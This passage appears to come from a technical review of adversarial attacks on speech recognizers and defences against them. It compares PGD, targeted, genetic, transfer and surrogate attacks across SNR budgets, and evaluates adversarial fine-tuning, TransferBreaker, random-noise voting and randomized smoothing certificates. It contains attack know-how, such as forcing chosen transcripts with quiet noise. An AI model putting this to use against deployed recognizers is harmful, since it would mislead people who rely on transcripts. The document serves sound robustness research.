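Olivier and Raj also ran attacks that work quite differently from PGD. The table gives their results for the same seven models.

| Model | Clean WER | Targeted attack: SNR | Targeted attack: success | Genetic attack: WER at about 20 dB | Transfer attack: WER at 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 14 dB | 66% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| LSTM encoder, CTC | 6.2% | 23 dB | 91% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
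| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 37 dB | 100% | 21.6% | 8.4% |
| Transformer encoder, CTC | 5.9% | 40 dB | 100% | 20.6% | 12.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.3% | 35 dB | 100% | 13.2% | 82.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 35 dB | 100% | 16.6% | 96.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.9% | 32 dB | 100% | 11.1% | 10.0% |

The targeted attack is Carlini and Wagner's, run on 100 recordings. The attack's search determines the SNR, so a high value means that very quiet noise was enough. On the Transformer encoder, noise at 40 dB (a norm of 0.2 on the reference clip) produced the attacker's phrase every time. On the LSTM encoder-decoder, the attack used louder noise, at 14 dB (a norm of 4), and still failed on a third of the recordings.

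The genetic attack needs no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations, scores each by how much it raises the loss, and builds the next generation from the highest-scoring ones. After 2,000 rounds it had added 7 to 20 points to the WER. The LSTM encoder-decoder, the hardest model to make output a chosen phrase, had the highest WER of the seven.

For the transfer attack, Olivier and Raj computed perturbations on the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 base network, before any fine-tuning, and applied them to all seven models. The two recognizers fine-tuned from that network failed almost completely. The attack had little effect on the large wav2vec 2.0 model, which started from different weights.

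Another attack, Kenansville, deletes the weakest frequency components of the recording without using any model. It is based on the idea that recognizers rely on faint high-frequency detail more than people do. The perturbation is the deleted sound with its sign flipped, so the SNR limits how much energy the attack may remove, to 1% at 20 dB and 0.1% at 30 dB. Above 20 dB the attack hardly changed the WER of any model, and below 20 dB listeners easily noticed the damage. The attack's inventors had reported better results, but on lower-quality recordings, and Olivier and Raj suggest that it may work best on speech that is already difficult for a recognizer.

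The paper's partial explanation for the disagreement between PGD and the targeted attack is that gradients can become uninformative in a deep network, so PGD may miss harmful perturbations that exist. The targeted attack works better with poor gradients, which fits the Transformer encoder-decoder's good result under PGD and bad one under the targeted attack. The paper does not explain the behaviour of the LSTMs.

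PGD can also fall far short of the worst case within its own budget. Xie and colleagues' attack generator takes the first second of a recording, uses a language model to predict the next words, and perturbs the following three seconds at an SNR of 20 dB. It raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 from 2.1% to 35.6%. PGD, with 40 steps and access to the whole recording, reached only 17.0% in the same window at the same SNR, even though the generator's perturbations were within its budget.

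The ranking of newer models also depends on the attack. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) attacked recognizers at SNRs from 10 to 40 dB, using either a perturbation tailored to each recording or a universal one. Among the nine English models in its main results, the large wav2vec 2.0 had the smallest rise in WER under the tailored attacks (31 points) and the largest under the universal one (17 points). The base version of Whisper had the largest rise under the tailored attacks (89 points) and the smallest under the universal one (3 points). The large Whisper, which did best on ordinary distortions, had a rise of 54 points under the tailored attacks.

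These benchmark scores are averages over several noise levels, so they don't show how performance changes with the noise level. A model that loses 100 points at 10 and 20 dB and nothing at 30 and 40 dB has the same average as one that loses 50 points at every level, but only the first is usable at 30 dB. A claim that a model is "robust at 30 dB" also means little unless it names the attack, its loss function and its number of steps.

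### Is 20 dB acceptable and 30 dB inaudible?

As a rule of thumb, Olivier and Raj treat noise as acceptable at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB and imperceptible at 30 to 40 dB. They did not run a listening test to set these values, and they warn that norms don't match human perception well.

Prescott and colleagues' quality scores allow a rough check. Untouched audio scores 4.64 on PESQ and 1 on STOI, which estimates how intelligible speech is. If the team's recordings, which peak at 1, have the same peak-to-RMS ratio as the reference clip, random noise within a bound of 0.02 gives an SNR of about 21 dB. Speech with this noise scored 1.63 on PESQ but 0.96 on STOI. PESQ was 2.97 at a bound of 0.005 (about 33 dB) and 4.30 at 0.001 (about 47 dB), still slightly below the score for untouched audio.

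The 20 dB threshold holds up as a claim about comprehension. The 30 dB threshold looks too generous, at least for steady hiss, since PESQ falls well below its maximum at a level that counts as imperceptible under the rule. But PESQ is a program's estimate, and 40 dB may well be quiet enough for most people on ordinary equipment. Whole-clip SNR can't settle whether people hear the noise because, like a peak limit, it ignores pauses and frequency. Olivier and Raj tried a variant of the targeted attack that hides the noise under the speech, and its SNRs were within 3 dB of the plain version's, so SNR hardly reflects the hiding.

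### The same 20 dB with different peaks

Xie and colleagues checked the perturbations their generator produced at a target SNR of 20 dB. The average SNR was between 20.03 and 20.08 dB in every condition, but the L-infinity norm varied widely.

| Generator trained on | Tested on | Average L-infinity norm | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | LibriSpeech | 0.034 | 0.011 |
| LibriSpeech | Common Voice | 0.044 | 0.035 |
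| Common Voice | LibriSpeech | 0.049 | 0.016 |
| Common Voice | Common Voice | 0.063 | 0.049 |

Part of the variation comes from the test recordings. Volunteers recorded the Common Voice clips on their own equipment at uneven levels, and an SNR limit scales the noise with the speech, which probably explains the larger spread. The training corpus also matters. On the same LibriSpeech test clips, the generator trained on Common Voice produced peaks 44% higher than the one trained on LibriSpeech, with the same energy. The average perturbation from the LibriSpeech generator would fall within an L-infinity bound of 0.04 and the average from the Common Voice generator would exceed it, though a paper would report both as 20 dB.

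All four averages are also far above 0.005, the cap that a 20 dB SNR implies for the reference clip. An attack confined to that cap is a much weaker threat than the one Xie and colleagues tested, even though both are nominally at 20 dB.

Conversions from L-infinity to SNR need equal care. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked nine versions of Whisper and report that L-infinity bounds of 0.005 and 0.0015 correspond to average SNRs of 38 and 49 dB. On the reference clip, the guaranteed SNRs are 20 and 30 dB. The reported figures may be peak-relative levels, since a peak of 0.4 is 38 dB above 0.005 and 48.5 dB above 0.0015. The results fit this reading, because L-infinity PGD at 0.0015 did more damage than L2 PGD at 40 dB for every version of Whisper. That would be odd if the L-infinity noise were 9 dB quieter, because the L2 attack could have used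 the same perturbation.

### Random noise as a control

Suppose an attack at 10 dB raises the WER to 60%. The attack may exploit a weakness in the recognizer, or the recognizer may cope badly with any noise that loud. To find out which, researchers now add random noise of the same size to the same recordings and measure the WER again.

Prescott and colleagues drew each noise sample at random between −ε and ε, using the same five bounds as in their PGD attack. At the largest bound, 0.02, noise raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 from 3.9% to 5.2%, while PGD raised it to 34.1%. Xie and colleagues found that white noise at 20 dB left the WER within 0.2 points of the WER on clean audio. In both cases the size of the perturbation can't explain the errors, so they must come from its calculated shape.

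The random-noise control matters most at low SNRs, where such noise does serious harm by itself. In the Whisper experiments, Olivier and Raj found that white noise at 0 dB, as strong as the speech, produced WERs from 33% for the large model to 93% for the smallest. The "small" model's WER was 52%, which strengthens the suspicion that Sun and colleagues' universal attack on it, at about −7 dB, succeeded partly by drowning out the speech.

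In the same experiments, PGD at 40 dB and white noise at 0 dB gave WERs within three points of each other for six of the nine Whisper versions. On those six, PGD did about the same damage as white noise with one ten-thousandth of the energy.

A random-noise control is fair only if its noise is as large as the adversarial noise. Prescott and colleagues' uniform noise carries up to 4.8 dB less energy than their PGD noise, though the similar quality scores suggest that this matters little. The mismatch is more serious in the WavLM table. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues generated Gaussian noise at a fixed RMS level of 0.01 and scaled it down only when it exceeded the target. On the reference clip, that level gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 dB, so the rows for 0 and 10 dB would contain identical noise, which explains why both show an increase of 4 points.

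White noise is also a lenient control, because recognizers handle hiss better than competing speech. At 10 dB, a single competing talker raised WavLM's WER by 46 points, as much as PGD on the CTC loss. At 20 dB, the talker added 10 points and PGD added 20 to 47. These figures need some caution because the paper lists exactly the same increases for wav2vec 2.0 in all fifteen conditions with ordinary sounds, and two different models are unlikely to agree that closely.

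## Training at 22 decibels and testing at 27

A signal-to-noise ratio can set the perturbation budget for both training and testing, and the two budgets can differ. In an October 2026 paper, Nafez and colleagues train recognizers against perturbations at 22 dB and test them at 27 dB, so the perturbations are louder in training. To measure how much the result depends on what the attacker knows, they also attack the same recognizers at the same loudness with four levels of knowledge.

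Companies commonly download a public recognizer (the base model), fine-tune it on their own recordings and keep the result (the target model) private. An attacker can't see the target model, but can craft a perturbation against the base model and use it on the target, which is called a transfer attack. The perturbation usually still works because fine-tuning leaves most of the base model's weaknesses in place. Fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech instead of 30 lowered the WER under attack by only four or five points, to about 82%.

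The main experiments start from four base models. Two are versions of Whisper, medium and large-v3-turbo. The other two, wav2vec2-large (pretrained on 53 languages) and MMS-1B (which covers more than 1,000), use CTC. The team fine-tuned each model separately in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic on about 30 hours of Common Voice recordings, then tested it on about four more hours, for a total of twelve combinations of model and language.

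### Both budgets on the reference clip

The bound is the L-infinity cap computed earlier from the recording's average power. For the reference clip, the cap is 0.0022 at 27 dB and 0.0040 at 22 dB.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | 22 dB | 27 dB |
| Largest change to a sample | 0.0040 | 0.0022 |
| Same, on the 16-bit scale | 130 | 73 |
| Peak-relative level | −40 dB | −45 dB |
| Largest possible L2 norm | 1.6 | 0.89 |
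| PGD steps | 10 | 50 |

The 5 dB difference multiplies the allowed amplitude by 1.8 and the allowed energy by 3.2.

Both attacks use PGD with momentum, stepping along the sign of a running sum of gradients in which older gradients count for less. The training attack starts from zero and takes ten steps of 0.0010, so every sample of the perturbation ends at one of nine values between −0.0040 and 0.0040. The test attack halves its step size whenever ten steps in a row bring no improvement, so it can adjust each sample more finely.

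Nafez and colleagues argue that the training perturbations can be louder because nobody has to listen to them, as long as accuracy on clean speech holds up. The extra loudness also makes up for the weaker ten-step attack.

This reasoning is partly right, because the 27 dB cube lies inside the 22 dB cube. A recognizer that withstood every perturbation allowed in training would also withstand every one allowed in the test. But training shows the network only the perturbations that PGD finds, and most of those are probably near the outer limit. Wong and colleagues' single-step experiments on images showed that a network can resist perturbations at the edge of a budget and still fail on smaller ones. Training with ten PGD steps reduces that risk but does not remove it.

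To check other loudness levels, the team attacked the Polish versions of Whisper-medium and wav2vec2-large at 17, 22, 27, 32 and 37 dB. On the reference clip, these levels cap the perturbation at 0.0071, 0.0040, 0.0022, 0.0013 and 0.0007. The team presents the results as a graph without printed values and concludes that its method stays robust over the whole range. However, only the 17 dB test is louder than the training budget, and all the perturbations were computed on the base model, which makes the attack the easiest kind to resist.

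The sweep also can't show that 22 dB was a good choice, because every model in it was trained with the same budget. To test that choice, the team would have to train a second model at 27 dB and compare the two on the 27 dB test. Their argument for the louder budget is plausible, but they report no such comparison.

### Results against the public base model

The table gives average WER over the three languages, in percent. "Attacked" WER is measured under perturbations computed on the base model at 27 dB. Standard adversarial fine-tuning computes its training perturbations on the model being trained. TransferBreaker is the team's own method.

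| Model | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: attacked | Standard adversarial: clean | Standard adversarial: attacked | TransferBreaker: clean | TransferBreaker: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 15.6 | 93.4 | 19.0 | 48.4 | 17.8 | 27.5 |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 15.7 | 83.4 | 17.5 | 43.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |
| wav2vec2-large | 18.3 | 100.4 | 24.0 | 41.4 | 22.4 | 31.4 |
| MMS-1B | 15.9 | 93.1 | 20.5 | 38.0 | 18.5 | 26.4 |
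| All | 16.4 | 92.6 | 20.3 | 42.8 | 18.9 | 27.8 |

A WER near 93% means the transcript is useless, but it may not look wrong. In one example, Whisper turns a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late into a subtitler's credit and a thank-you for watching. A reader who hadn't heard the audio would have no reason to suspect an attack on the recognizer.

TransferBreaker's 27.8% is only 8.9 points above its WER on clean speech, compared with a gap of 22.5 points for standard adversarial fine-tuning.

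### Why base-model perturbations are easier to train against

In standard adversarial fine-tuning, every weight update changes the model's weak points, and the next attack targets the new ones. Base-AFT, the main component of TransferBreaker, instead computes the training perturbations on the frozen base model. Each recording then gets the same perturbation on every pass through the data, so the network learns from a fixed set of perturbed recordings, much as it would with ordinary noisy speech.

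A small calculation shows how much less this asks of the network. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each sample's gradient times its change. Let g be the gradient of the target model and b the gradient of the base model. An attacker who knows g changes every sample by ε in the direction of g's sign, which raises the target's loss by

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … )

An attacker who knows only b follows b's signs, which changes the target's loss by

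ε × (g₁ × sign(b₁) + g₂ × sign(b₂) + … )

Suppose a recording has three samples, g is (3, −2, 1), and b has the signs (+, +, −). An attacker who knows g raises the loss by 6ε, but one who knows only b changes it by (3 − 2 − 1)ε = 0. Standard adversarial training would still have to shrink all three components of g, while Base-AFT would have no increase in loss to reduce.

On the reference clip, standard training has to make 160,000 gradients small, while Base-AFT only has to make one sum small, and positive and negative terms in that sum can cancel. This cancellation is also the method's weakness, because an attacker who learns g can still raise the loss by 6ε.

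(The calculation is exact only for very small perturbations. Nafez and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that it explains much of the vulnerability at practical sizes too.)

The results agree with the calculation. For the three models other than turbo, Base-AFT alone gave an average WER of 27.3% under attack, compared with 42.6% for standard adversarial fine-tuning. Its clean WER was also lower, at 18.9% against 21.2%. Doubling standard training from four passes through the data to eight lowered the attacked WER of Whisper-medium in Polish only from 44.0% to 41.5%, while Base-AFT reached 22.4% in four passes.

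### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has read the paper can download the base model, apply the same defensive training to other speech data, and compute perturbations on the resulting copy, called a surrogate. This can work better than using the base model because the surrogate more closely resembles the target, and it requires no queries to the target.

Nafez and colleagues built such surrogates from audiobook recordings for three of the models in Polish and Portuguese. Against Base-AFT alone, average WER was 23.0% with perturbations from the base model and 56.7% with perturbations from the surrogates. Most of the protection depended on the attacker using the public model.

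The rest of TransferBreaker is meant to close this gap. For half the training examples, it computes the perturbation from the gradients of both models, and the target's share of the mixture rises from 5% at the first step to 50% at the last. It also adds a penalty that keeps the target's internal representation of a perturbed recording close to the base model's representation of the clean one.

With these additions, TransferBreaker's WER under surrogate attack fell to 43.1%, compared with 45.0% for standard adversarial fine-tuning. On the same six combinations of model and language, base-model perturbations gave WERs of 24.0% for TransferBreaker and 37.6% for standard training. TransferBreaker's lead is therefore about 14 points under base-model perturbations but about 2 points under surrogate attack.

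Two points is little enough that I would call it a tie if each model were trained again.

The team reports no error bars. They also don't say how the surrogate used to attack the standard-trained model was trained, and a mismatch in training method between the two models could easily move the result by two points.

The next table gives the average WER of TransferBreaker for Whisper-medium and wav2vec2-large in Polish and Portuguese. The perturbation stays at 27 dB, or 0.0022 per sample on the reference clip, and only the attacker's knowledge changes.

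| What the attacker has | WER |
|---|---|
| The public base model | 25.9% |
| The base model, the training method and other speech data | 44.6% |
| The base model, the training method and the target's own training data | 49.1% |
| The target model itself | 57.8% |

Knowing the target's weights is enough to more than double the WER, adding 32 points. In the WavLM tests by Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues, making the perturbation 10 dB louder, from 30 to 20 dB, added 12 points for one PGD attack and 33 for the other. The comparison is loose because WavLM had no defence in those tests, but obtaining the target's weights seems to help an attacker about as much as making the noise 10 dB louder.

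Even when the surrogate has the same data, method and starting weights as the target but a different random seed, attacks built on it fall about nine points short of the white-box attack. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives some protection. Against an attacker who has them, TransferBreaker is no better than standard adversarial fine-tuning, which averaged 57.6%, and Base-AFT alone is worse, at 65.6%.

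Extra computation helped the attacker much less than extra knowledge. Whisper-medium's WER in Polish ranged only from 22.5% to 26.0% across eight attack programs run from the base model at 27 dB. The strongest of the eight randomly shifts, stretches or filters the audio at each step, which keeps the perturbation from fitting the base model too closely. It beat the attack behind the headline figures in all six combinations tested, by two points on average, so the 27.8% is probably slightly too low. Attacking six surrogate checkpoints at once took about twelve times as much gradient computation as attacking one and added only about two points.

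### What 27 dB sounds like, and what the training costs

Nafez and colleagues call their test perturbations nearly imperceptible. About four hours of perturbed Polish speech scored 0.97 on STOI, which estimates intelligibility, and 3.0 on PESQ, where untouched speech scores about 4.6. The noise is a steady hiss that they say may be faintly audible between words. If the pauses in the reference clip have a background level of 0.002, a hiss of 0.0022 is slightly louder than the background, and the training noise, at 0.0040, is twice the background level. The scores are better evidence that the speech is easy to understand than that the noise is nearly imperceptible, and the team did not run a listening test.

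Fine-tuning Whisper-medium with TransferBreaker took 5.2 hours per pass through 30 hours of audio, 1.8 times as long as standard adversarial fine-tuning and about 12 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Much of the extra time goes into the mixed perturbations, which need gradients from two models at every step. Using both types of perturbation on every recording, instead of choosing one at random, lengthened the full run from 20.8 to 40.5 hours and improved WER under attack by only 0.4 points.

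### The price on clean speech

Most recordings that a deployed recognizer transcribes are not under attack, so users are regularly affected when a defence raises the error rate on clean speech. The untouched base models have an average clean WER of 24.5%, and ordinary fine-tuning lowers it to 16.4%. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, clean WER is 3.9 points higher with standard adversarial fine-tuning and 2.5 points higher with TransferBreaker.

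Standard adversarial fine-tuning raises error rates by widely varying amounts. In Portuguese, it raises Whisper-large-v3-turbo's error rate only from 12.6% to 12.9%, but wav2vec2-large's from 19.8% to 26.4%.

On clean audio, the ordinarily fine-tuned Whisper-medium had a WER 2.4 points lower than the TransferBreaker version. On Polish speech compressed with an old mobile-phone codec, the TransferBreaker version did better, with a WER of 15.6% against 17.8%. With babble noise at 15 dB, the two were about equal (13.2% and 12.9%). A company that transcribes phone calls might therefore lose no accuracy by training this way.

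The weight on the adversarial examples also affects clean accuracy. TransferBreaker weights the loss on perturbed recordings four times as heavily as the loss on clean ones. Raising the weight to six increased the clean WER of Whisper-medium in Polish from 12.0% to 13.2% and did not improve its WER under attack. A training budget that is too loud might do the same, but testing this would require training one recognizer at several budgets and reporting the clean WER at each. Recent work on recognizers doesn't seem to include such an experiment, and the closest results disagree.

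In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, four kinds of adversarial training raised the clean WER of Whisper-small in English from 4.75% to between 5.70% and 5.86%. In Chinese, the character error rate fell from 6.29% to between 5.22% and 5.87%. Training data may explain this improvement better than adversarial training does, because the defended Chinese models had trained on the main part of the corpus and the undefended one on its smaller development set.

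*Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) reports that adversarial training lowered the WER on clean recordings by 1.8 points from a baseline of 18.3%, and the WER under attack from as much as 90% to 55%.

*MetaCORA* (Dai, Chan and colleagues, 2026) varies the perturbation size, but within a single training run. It adjusts the size according to how well a Cantonese version of Whisper does on validation recordings, and the resulting model has a lower WER than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning. The method searches for the size that most improves recognition, which may not be one that stops an attacker.

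Outside speech, *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) compares several training budgets. One form of adversarial training raised the score on unperturbed bird recordings from 0.47 to about 0.54 (1 is perfect), and the score hardly changed across budgets.

One possible explanation is that perturbed recordings act as extra training data, which helps most when real data are scarce or unlike the test recordings. Nafez and colleagues' results in Finnish and Vietnamese count against this as a general rule. With only about two and a half hours of speech in each language, TransferBreaker still raised clean WER, from 15.8% to 17.6% in Finnish and from 20.7% to 22.1% in Vietnamese.

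### Training and testing at the same 30 dB

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, 2026), another October paper from an overlapping team, uses 30 dB for both training and testing. It works with backbones, which are large pretrained networks that turn audio into internal representations. A developer can leave the backbone unchanged and train a small classifier on top for each new task. With full adversarial training, the developer would lose this convenience, because the whole backbone must be updated for every task.

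They therefore make the backbone robust once, before anyone has chosen a task. On 100 hours of unlabelled speech, a ten-step PGD attack searches for the perturbation that most disturbs the backbone's hidden layers, and training reduces that disturbance. A second term in the loss keeps the representation of clean speech close to the original. Without that term, the disturbance shrank more but clean accuracy fell by 21 points, because a network can become insensitive to noise by losing its sensitivity to speech as well. The developer then trains the classifier on clean recordings only, and a last step moves its decision boundaries farther from those recordings.

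The budget is an L2 ball with a radius of 0.63 on the reference clip. It differs from TransferBreaker's 27 dB cap in more than loudness. Noise of ±0.0022 in every sample has a norm of 0.89 and falls outside the ball, but the ball allows short clicks far above the cap.

The table shows clean accuracy and then robust accuracy for the large wav2vec 2.0. Robust accuracy is the share of recordings that the system classifies correctly under all four attacks, each with 50 steps and two restarts.

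| Task | Ordinary backbone | Stabilized backbone | Full adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting keywords | 95.2% / 5.5% | 92.3% / 67.4% | 91.0% / 82.9% |
| Recognizing the intent of a command | 94.1% / 2.7% | 91.6% / 66.7% | 90.8% / 77.5% |
| Identifying the speaker | 87.6% / 0.5% | 83.6% / 37.7% | 82.1% / 53.0% |
| Recognizing emotion | 67.5% / 0.8% | 64.0% / 29.6% | 62.6% / 38.7% |

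Full adversarial training is the reference for what a developer could achieve by training separately for each task. It averages 63.0% robust accuracy, against 50.4% for the stabilized backbone, and takes 10.7 GPU-hours per task. Stabilizing the backbone takes 18.9 GPU-hours once and then 0.37 per task, so it uses less total compute from the second task on. The stabilized backbone's clean accuracy is also about one percentage point higher.

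The four attacks did different amounts of damage at 30 dB. Averaged over the tasks, the stabilized system's accuracy was 53% under an attack that pushes recordings toward the nearest decision boundary, 54% under PGD on the classification loss, and 64% under an attack that displaces the internal representation. The same approach of displacing the representation was the more damaging one in the WavLM transcription tests. It probably did less here because the backbone had trained against that kind of displacement.

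The least damaging attack, at 66%, shapes its noise to be hard to hear under the speech. A fixed SNR puts this attack at a disadvantage because the shaping restricts the noise it can use, and the budget allows no extra energy in return. A real attacker who hides noise that well could probably make it louder than 30 dB allows without it being noticed.

Mousavi and colleagues also tested the intent task at 24, 27, 30, 33 and 36 dB, which correspond to L2 radii from 1.26 down to 0.32 on the reference clip. The order of the methods stayed the same, but the training budget was again fixed at 30 dB.

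None of these experiments tests transcription. The classifiers average the backbone's output over the whole recording and choose one label from a fixed list. A perturbation that garbles one word of the reference clip might affect 20 of its 500 frames and barely move that average, but still cause a transcription error. The robust accuracies therefore can't be converted into word error rates, and a recognizer built on the stabilized backbone could do considerably worse than they suggest.

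## Random noise in place of worst-case noise

PGD makes adversarial training several times slower than ordinary training. A faster approach is to train the recognizer on speech with random noise added, which adds almost no computation, and to add fresh noise to each recording when someone uses the recognizer. The trainer does not need to choose an attack, but still has to choose the loudness of the noise, given by its standard deviation σ.

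Adding noise at the time of use comes from randomized smoothing, a defence for image classifiers that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. The random noise is meant to drown out the attacker's quieter signal, so the defender only needs a recognizer that copes with steady hiss. On the reference clip, the SNR is 14 dB at σ = 0.01 and 8 dB at σ = 0.02. The hiss is plainly audible at both levels, but nobody has to hear it because the program adds it after the recording arrives.

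### A vote among noisy transcripts

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) tested a simple random-noise defense on DeepSpeech 2 and a Transformer. They trained both models with added noise of σ between 0 and 0.3 (the upper end is 16 dB louder than the reference clip), then added noise with σ = 0.01 to each test recording and transcribed it once. Under seven-step PGD with an L-infinity bound of 0.01, WER fell from 97.5% to 85.6% for DeepSpeech 2 and from 22.6% to 15.9% for the Transformer. Clean WER rose from 10.9% to 14.7% for DeepSpeech 2 and from 4.4% to 5.6% for the Transformer. These modest gains may be overstated, because the attack did not account for the random noise.

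Olivier and Raj (2021) added a stronger test and a word-by-word vote, since the transcripts of noisy copies rarely agree on a whole sentence. The vote uses ROVER, a 1997 program for merging the output of several recognizers. It aligns the transcripts by the time of each word in the audio and keeps the most common word at each position. If three copies give "turn of the light", "turn off a light" and "burn off the light", the vote gives "turn off the light", which none of the copies produced.

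They used 16 copies, since 32 were no more accurate and voting became impractically slow above about 50. To help the recognizer handle the noise, they either fine-tuned it for one pass through noisy speech or put a classical noise filter in front of it, which needs no retraining. The table shows the WER of DeepSpeech 2 without an attack. With no noise and no defence, it is 9.7%.

| Defence | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
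|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 27% | 63% |
| Noise and vote | 20% | 50% |
| Noise, filter and vote | 14% | 26% |
| Noise after training on noise | 11% | 16% |
| Noise after training on noise, and vote | 9% | 12% |

Training on noise made the largest difference. With the vote as well, the defence cost nothing on clean speech at σ = 0.01 and about two points at σ = 0.02. (One passage in the paper gives the noise levels as 0.1 and 0.2, but the SNRs beside them, 10 to 14 dB and 7 to 11 dB, fit 0.01 and 0.02.)

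### Testing the defence with an attacker who expects noise

Random noise can make an attack look weaker than it is. The gradient changes with every draw of the noise, so an attacker who uses one gradient per step partly follows the noise. Averaging gradients over many draws, known as expectation over transformation, fixes this. Olivier and Raj averaged 16 gradients at each of 50 PGD steps. They could not backpropagate through the noise filter, so they computed gradients as if the filter left the audio unchanged. For the trained defence at σ = 0.02, averaging raised the WER at 35 dB from 29% to 34%, with similar increases at 30 and 25 dB.

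This is a reasonable adaptive attack, although 16 draws may not be enough to remove the noise from the gradient. The next table gives the WER of DeepSpeech 2 on 100 recordings at each PGD budget. Olivier and Raj count any WER above 100% as 100%.

| Defence | No attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 63 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
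| Training on noise only, σ = 0.01 | 12 | 50 | 64 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Training and noise at use, σ = 0.01 | 11 | 30 | 46 | 57 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| The same with a vote | 9 | 31 | 43 | 59 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Training, noise and vote, σ = 0.02 | 14 | 34 | 46 | 60 | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| Filter, noise and vote, σ = 0.02 | 36 | 40 | 46 | 56 | 71 | 83 | 100 |

The undefended recognizer failed completely at 25 dB, while the recognizers that added noise at inference did so only at 15 or 10 dB. On the reference clip, these levels cap the change to each sample at 0.0028 for the undefended recognizer and at 0.0089 or 0.016 for the others.

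The paper's abstract overstates the results by claiming robustness to all attacks that use inaudible noise. At 35 dB, the best defended recognizer had a WER of 31%, more than three times its WER without an attack, and at 30 dB its WER was above 40%. The vote helped on clean speech but made little difference under attack. Doubling σ did not help against the quieter attacks either.

In their Whisper paper, Olivier and Raj added noise with σ = 0.02 to the input of the base model. WER under PGD at 35 dB fell from 90.3% to 35.6%, but clean WER rose from 3.4% to 9.6%. At σ = 0.03, WER was higher both under attack (37.6%) and on clean speech (18.9%). The paper does not mention averaging gradients in this test, so the WERs under attack may be too low.

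### Counting the noise an attack needs

Olivier and Raj also ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack with no fixed limit on the perturbation. Such an attack can almost always force the chosen phrase, so its success rate is a poor measure of a defence. They instead reported the SNR at which the attack succeeded.

| Defence of DeepSpeech 2 | SNR the attack needed | L2 norm, reference clip | WER against the attacker's phrase |
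|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 dB | 0.9 | 0% |
| MP3 compression | 16 dB | 3.2 | 3% |
| Training, noise and vote, σ = 0.01 | 14 dB | 4.0 | 8% |
| Filter, noise and vote, σ = 0.01 | 10 dB | 6.3 | 4% |
| Training, noise and vote, σ = 0.02 | 8 dB | 8.0 | 6% |
| Filter, noise and vote, σ = 0.02 | 5 dB | 11.2 | 6% |

At 5 to 8 dB, the perturbation has about half the amplitude of the speech, so any listener would notice it.

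This test measures the budget needed to reach a fixed outcome, whereas an ordinary test measures the damage at a fixed budget. It is more informative when a fixed budget can't separate the models, as at 10 dB in the PGD table, where every defence has a WER of 100%. It also helps when nobody agrees on the budget, because readers can compare the result with the loudness they consider noticeable.

However, a successful attack shows only that its own noise was enough, and a better attack might need less. Carlini and Wagner's improved loss lowered the distortion by 7 dB on the same DeepSpeech network, so an evaluator who had tried only the older loss would have made the recognizer look 7 dB stronger, about half the 13 dB that the trained defence gained at σ = 0.01. A weak attack also makes a defence look stronger at a fixed budget, but readers are more likely to ask whether the attack was strong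 enough when they see a low WER than when they see an SNR, which looks like a fixed property of the recognizer.

The measure can also favour an inaccurate recognizer. At σ = 0.01, attacking the version with the filter took 4 dB more noise than attacking the version trained on noise, but its clean WER on the same 100 recordings was 20%, against 9%. MP3 compression came within 2 dB of the trained defence at σ = 0.01, yet its WER under PGD at 30 dB was 71%, against 43%. The measure probably also understates the benefit of the defences slightly, because the undefended recognizer transcribed the attacker's phrase exactly, while the defended ones still got 3% to 8% of its words wrong and correcting those would take more noise.

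### What a guarantee would cover

For classifiers, randomized smoothing comes with a theorem. Suppose the network gives the same label to a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution has a share p of its values below it. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so σ = 0.01 gives a certified radius R of about 0.023. On the reference clip that is an SNR of roughly 59 dB, or, if spread evenly, about two units per sample on the 16-bit scale. This is only an illustration of what the formula would give for a classifier.

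The radius is tiny compared with the noise, which has a norm of about 4 on this clip. That noise is spread over 160,000 independent directions, and in any one of them, including the direction of the attacker's δ, its standard deviation σ is only about 0.01. The theorem has to hold for the worst possible network, which might respond to exactly that direction and could easily detect a shift of many times 0.01. A perturbation at 30 dB can have a norm of 0.63, or 63 times σ. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the 43% WER at 30 dB, which is only the worst result PGD found.

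Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, computed certificates for real audio using 10,000 noisy copies of each recording. As σ rose from 0.0025 to 0.02, the median certified SNR fell from 84 to 66 dB for one-second spoken keywords and from 91 to 73 dB for five-second environmental sounds.

At each σ, the median radius was the same for both collections (0.008 for σ = 0.0025) and was the largest the procedure can return. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, we can conclude only that p is at least 0.9993 at the required confidence, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. The 7 dB gap between the collections is due to recording length, because a recording five times as long at the same level has five times the energy but the same radius.

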